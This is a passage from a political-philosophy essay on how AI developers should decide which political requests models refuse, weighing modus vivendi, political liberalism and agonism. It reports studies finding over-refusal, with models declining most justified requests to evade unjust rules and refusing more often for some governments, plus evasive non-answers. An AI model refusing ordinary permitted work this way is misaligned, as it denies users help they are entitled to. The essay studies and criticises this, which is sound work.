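The request about the electoral roll is difficult because there are legitimate reasons to remove voters. Officials have to remove people who have died or moved away, and some American states let voters challenge other people's registrations. A model should explain how to report a relative's death. This request is objectionable because the user wants to remove people who oppose him, and so does the second user. The second user doesn't mention religion, but that gives political liberals and agonists no reason to treat him differently.

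If the first user asked only how registration challenges work, his creed might matter, because his earlier statement of it would be some evidence of what he planned to do. But it would be a weak reason to refuse to explain a public procedure, which his neighbours also need to understand to protect their own registrations.

*PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests that would shift power, includes a similar request in which the user states no creed. He chairs a national records commission in a country where a citizens' assembly officially settles disputed facts. The commission's charter is about to change, and he wants a strategy for taking over the assembly's authority himself. Eighteen of the 24 models refused to help.

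These refusals are harder to defend than a refusal to help strike people from the roll, because legislatures often move powers from one body to another and the assembly's members would keep their votes. A Rawlsian could help the chairman argue openly for his reform. An agonist would have more reason to refuse, because the chairman wants sole authority to settle disputes that other people could previously help settle.

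### Refusing what would break the peace

A developer who followed modus vivendi theory would refuse requests that threatened a peace accepted by the groups who use the system, and help with almost everything else. An advantage of this rule is that the developer would not need to decide whose creed is reasonable. Someone who thinks his neighbours are damned would get the same service as they do. The developer could also explain its refusals to him without appealing to equality, since the peace protects his faith too.

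But the terms of a peace depend on what each party can do to the others. A user who cancels his subscription costs the developer very little. A large customer can cancel a valuable contract, and a government can block the service throughout a country. If these threats determine what a model refuses, a lone user has little leverage.

Recent tests suggest that models treat some governments more gently than others. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, tested ten commercial models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). The models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and poems about permissive countries, but 34% of those about restrictive ones. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would produce a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but not one criticising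 Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

The Oversight Board sent its requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so local law did not obviously require these refusals. The Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* warns that such restrictions, deliberate or not, could amount to "censorship-by-proxy".

Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, changing only the place named in each political request. Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of those about a foreign country. One of them, Kimi, gave detailed advice on organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city but refused to do the same for Chinese cities. American models showed a smaller gap, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none about the foreign country.

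The Chinese-developed models also refused 54% of requests to mobilise supporters of the government, compared with 24% of requests to express support for it. A rule meant to prevent crowds might explain this difference, since a crowd can become a problem for a government whatever brought it together. A rule meant only to protect the government from criticism would not explain it, because both kinds of request favour the government.

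None of these tests proves that developers gave in to governments. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the pattern came from regulation, general caution or the models' training text. Horton would not count terms obtained through serious threats as a modus vivendi, but a government that promises to block a service will say it is only enforcing its laws.

The result is worst for people who have nothing to bargain with. Suppose the second user belongs to a large party and his opponents are a small, peaceful minority. Striking them from the roll would not start a fight, so a developer concerned only with keeping the peace would have no firm reason to refuse. Like group C in the bargaining example, the minority would be safe only if the developer added a moral rule to protect it.

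### Refusing projects against equal rights

Political liberalism gives that minority much better protection. A developer who followed it would serve every user as an equal citizen but refuse to help anyone take away other people's equal basic rights. The first user would get help with his tax form and his arguments, but neither user would get help striking opponents from the roll.

The developer could also give a reason that does not depend on anyone's religion. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which applies Rawls's principle of legitimacy to automated decisions, lists equality in basic political rights among its examples of public reasons. Fear of bad publicity would not be a public reason, although it may often be the real reason for a refusal.

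This rule makes the developer the judge of which projects are compatible with equality. Suppose a user wants a policy paper on taking the vote away from people convicted of serious crimes. Some citizens think that is a fair penalty, and others think it denies prisoners equal citizenship. A national court can settle the question for one country, and a later court or parliament can revisit it. A developer's staff would decide it for users in many countries.

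Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, show why it would be a mistake for staff to try to avoid such judgements by following the law. They used an AI system to generate requests for help evading 1,290 rules. Some of the rules were just and fairly applied. The rest were unjust or absurd, came from an authority with no right to make them, were unfairly applied, or allowed a justified exception. One request came from a journalist living under authoritarian censorship.

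The models failed to help in 75.4% of the cases where the user had a good reason to evade the rule. They did distinguish these cases to some extent, since they helped evade just rules only 4.2% of the time. They often discussed whether a bad rule should be obeyed, but usually declined to help. Making them more permissive would not solve the problem, because Grok-4 helped users evade 58% of the defective rules but also a third of the just ones.

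Legality also fails as a test in the opposite way, as in the electoral roll example, where a lawful procedure serves an unjust purpose. A developer who wants to protect equal rights therefore cannot rely on the law alone to decide which requests an AI should refuse.

It is unclear how well models could make this judgement themselves. Pattison and colleagues kept only cases whose injustice would be immediately obvious to an impartial observer, so they could not measure how models perform on disputed cases, such as whether prisoners should vote, where mistakes seem most likely. At worst, a company following this rule would mistake its employees' politics for the requirements of equal citizenship and refuse to help one side of an ordinary dispute in every conversation.

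### Refusing to silence opponents

An agonist would worry less about offensive political aims than about attempts to end political debate. A developer who followed agonism would have its AI help users make the strongest case for positions that others hate, but refuse to help them stop opponents from voting, speaking or organising.

Suppose one user wants a leaflet supporting a ban on headscarves in schools, and another wants one opposing it. A Rawlsian developer who thought the ban violated freedom of conscience might refuse the first user. An agonist could treat the dispute as one about what liberty means and help both users write fierce leaflets. If the first user then asked how to shut down the other user's newspaper, the agonist would refuse.

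Under this rule, the developer has to judge a narrower question than whether a policy is compatible with equality, but some cases are still difficult. Someone who wants to ban foreign funding of political groups may be trying to protect elections from outside interference or to bankrupt his critics. A politician can also present the removal of his opponents as a technical reform.

Agonists also think any line must remain open to challenge, which is harder for AI refusals to meet. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes the "Agonistic Arena", a metaphor that designers can use when building AI systems that people can contest. Most users of a commercial chatbot have no comparable way to contest its rules. They can argue with the model, but this won't change the developer's rule. Admitting that the line is political therefore does little for the people whose requests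 are refused.

For a general chatbot, an arena would need at least a public statement of the rule, evidence of how the model applies it, and a place where users could argue for a change. The first user should be able to argue there that the model ought to write his leaflet, though the developer could listen to him and still keep the rule. If the developer excluded him from that debate as well, the people with the strongest reason to challenge the rule would have no way to do so.

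### Refusing by inferred identity

If a developer tried to identify extremists and refuse all their requests, the policy would have drawbacks, which some invented figures illustrate.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 are violent extremists. A detector catches 95% of the extremists and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

- It catches 950 extremists and misses 50.
- It wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,000 users, or 49,950 people.
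- It therefore flags 50,900 people, of whom only 950, or 1.9%, are extremists.

Because extremists are so rare, the detector flags about 53 other people for every extremist it catches. For even half of the flagged users to be extremists, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand non-extremists.

The errors may also fall more heavily on one group. Suppose 20,000 of the innocent users belong to a small religion whose vocabulary resembles that of an extremist movement. The detector might wrongly flag 30% of them, or 6,000 people, but only 4.5% of the other innocent users. Its overall error rate would still be about 5%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not notice the disparity.

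Whether other providers would help the people it flagged depends on whether their detectors make the same mistakes. If a second company's detector had the same error rate but made its mistakes independently, about 2,500 innocent people would fail both tests, compared with all 49,950 if the two companies used the same detector. Real detectors probably fall in between, because developers train them on similar material. The availability of other models is therefore a much weaker defence of a refusal when those models may make the same mistakes.

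The same detector would be more useful if the developer looked at requests first. Suppose 2,000 users ask for something that could help with an attack, and 500 of them are extremists. The detector would flag 475 of the extremists and 75 of the other 1,500 users. About 86% of the people flagged would be extremists, and the 75 users flagged by mistake would be denied an answer to a risky request rather than help with their taxes.

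What counts as a mistake also depends on the definition of extremism. *Beyond the pale* (2026), which searches for extremist speech in the text used to train models, combines three definitions. The first covers promoting an intolerant ideology that aims to destroy other people's fundamental rights. The second requires the belief that one's own group cannot succeed or survive without hostile action against outsiders. The third describes extremist groups and parties by traits such as fanaticism, refusal to compromise and willingness to use any means.

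The man who wants to restrict the vote to members of his faith may fit the definition about destroying rights before he asks for anything, but he may not fit the one about using any means until he asks for the threat. *Beyond the pale* counts a document as extremist if it fits any of the three definitions, which is sensible for finding material that a narrower search would miss. A developer who used the same test to decide whom to serve would flag many more people than one who used a narrower test.

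All three theories give developers reasons to avoid such a policy. A modus vivendi theorist would ask who had broken the peace, and a political liberal would serve people whose projects she rejected. Mouffe's category of the enemy comes closest to a status that could follow someone into every conversation, but her worry about who draws the line applies strongly when no user can see that line.

### Arguing or only declining

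A model that refuses a request could also try to change the user's mind. Experiments suggest that AI systems can sometimes use evidence to change people's minds about conspiracy theories, but not that they can talk committed extremists out of their aims. Developers still have to decide when a model should try.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to keep conflicts of value visible, which is one reason for a model to argue with the first user. If it politely changed the subject whenever he mentioned voting, it would hide the conflict between him and the people he wants to exclude.

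Most people don't consult a chatbot to be corrected. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an OpenAI rule that refusals should typically be one sentence long and never preachy. It found that Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2 broke this rule by condemning a request for a deceptive recruitment message. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that users generally prefer refusals that give an explanation and offer alternatives. The rule and this preference are compatible, because a reason can be short. "I won't help remove people from the roll because of how they vote" is a complete explanation, and from it the user can see which rule to challenge.

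The model should argue with the first user when he asks for replies to his view. It should correct a false statement in a document it edits for him, because he might otherwise spread the error. It should not interrupt his tax return to defend universal suffrage. When he asks for the leaflet or help with the electoral roll, giving a short reason and offering to discuss it seems enough, since he can then choose whether to continue. It need only refuse the threat briefly, but if he seems ready to carry it out, trying to calm him matters more than winning the argument.

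Political liberals might want the model to go further and argue with the user, since Badano and Nuti expect citizens to press their unreasonable friends to reconsider. But one company's model is a poor substitute for many different friends. An agonist might welcome an argument for a different reason, but only with a real opponent, and a model isn't one because it has no vote to lose. The model can help a user understand what his opponents think, but he will learn more about how they feel by arguing with them.

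### Who sets the line and who reviews it

AI developers mostly decide what their models refuse. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) objects that this lets a few powerful companies determine what counts as harmful or helpful. It also finds that attempts to involve the public have been largely consultative. For example, about 1,000 Americans contributed to a set of principles for Anthropic's models, but Anthropic adopted only one of the principles the public had voted for.

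Peter and Devlin want communities to have more control over the models used in particular settings. This makes sense for a tool that advises voters in one country, where people can agree on what it is for. Community control is riskier for the first user's request, since his religious community might be happy to let a model write the leaflet. The people who would lose their votes also need a say, even if they never use that model.

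Governments have more authority than companies to make rules for everyone, but they also have an interest in silencing critics. Liu and colleagues found unequal treatment of governments, which shows the danger of letting every state add its own prohibitions. A law could safely require models to refuse requests to write threats, because almost everyone needs that protection and courts already know how to recognise threats. A law against "extremist" answers would give officials far more discretion.

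Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, thinks that a model's good behaviour cannot settle who has the right to control it. He uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that those with power over them exercise it rightfully, and proposes three principles for earning it. Institutions that the public already recognises should make the important rules, companies should explain those rules in terms people understand, and users should be able to get an impartial review. He grants that companies can make fairer decisions by setting up bodies like Meta's Oversight Board, but argues that such bodies cannot justify a company having so much power in the first place.

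A workable arrangement would probably divide the job among legislatures, courts, developers and an independent body. Legislatures could prohibit a short list of clear harms, and courts could review the list. Developers could publish their other rules and the reasons for them. The independent body could hear complaints and order a company to reconsider a single refusal or the rule itself. It would also need deadlines, because a user who wanted a campaign leaflet would need an answer before election day.

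Appeals would be much easier to handle if developers refused requests instead of people. A reviewer can read a request for a leaflet and decide whether the rule covers it. She would need to know much more about a user to review a judgement that he is an extremist. There might also be many such cases. In the invented example, reviewers would have nearly 5,000 to examine if only one in ten of the wrongly flagged users appealed.

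Complaints would not reveal every problem, because users rarely know how a model treats others. Outsiders can find some patterns by sending the same request with one detail changed, as Liu and colleagues did. They also need to count answers that avoid helping without openly refusing. These made up 23% of answers to political requests when Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

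In such a review, a modus vivendi theorist would ask whether a government or large customer had obtained special treatment. A political liberal would ask whether the rule protected equal rights for reasons that citizens of different faiths could share. An agonist would ask who chose the reviewers and how someone could replace them. The developer should not be able to decide either alone, because it would then be choosing the judges of its own rule.
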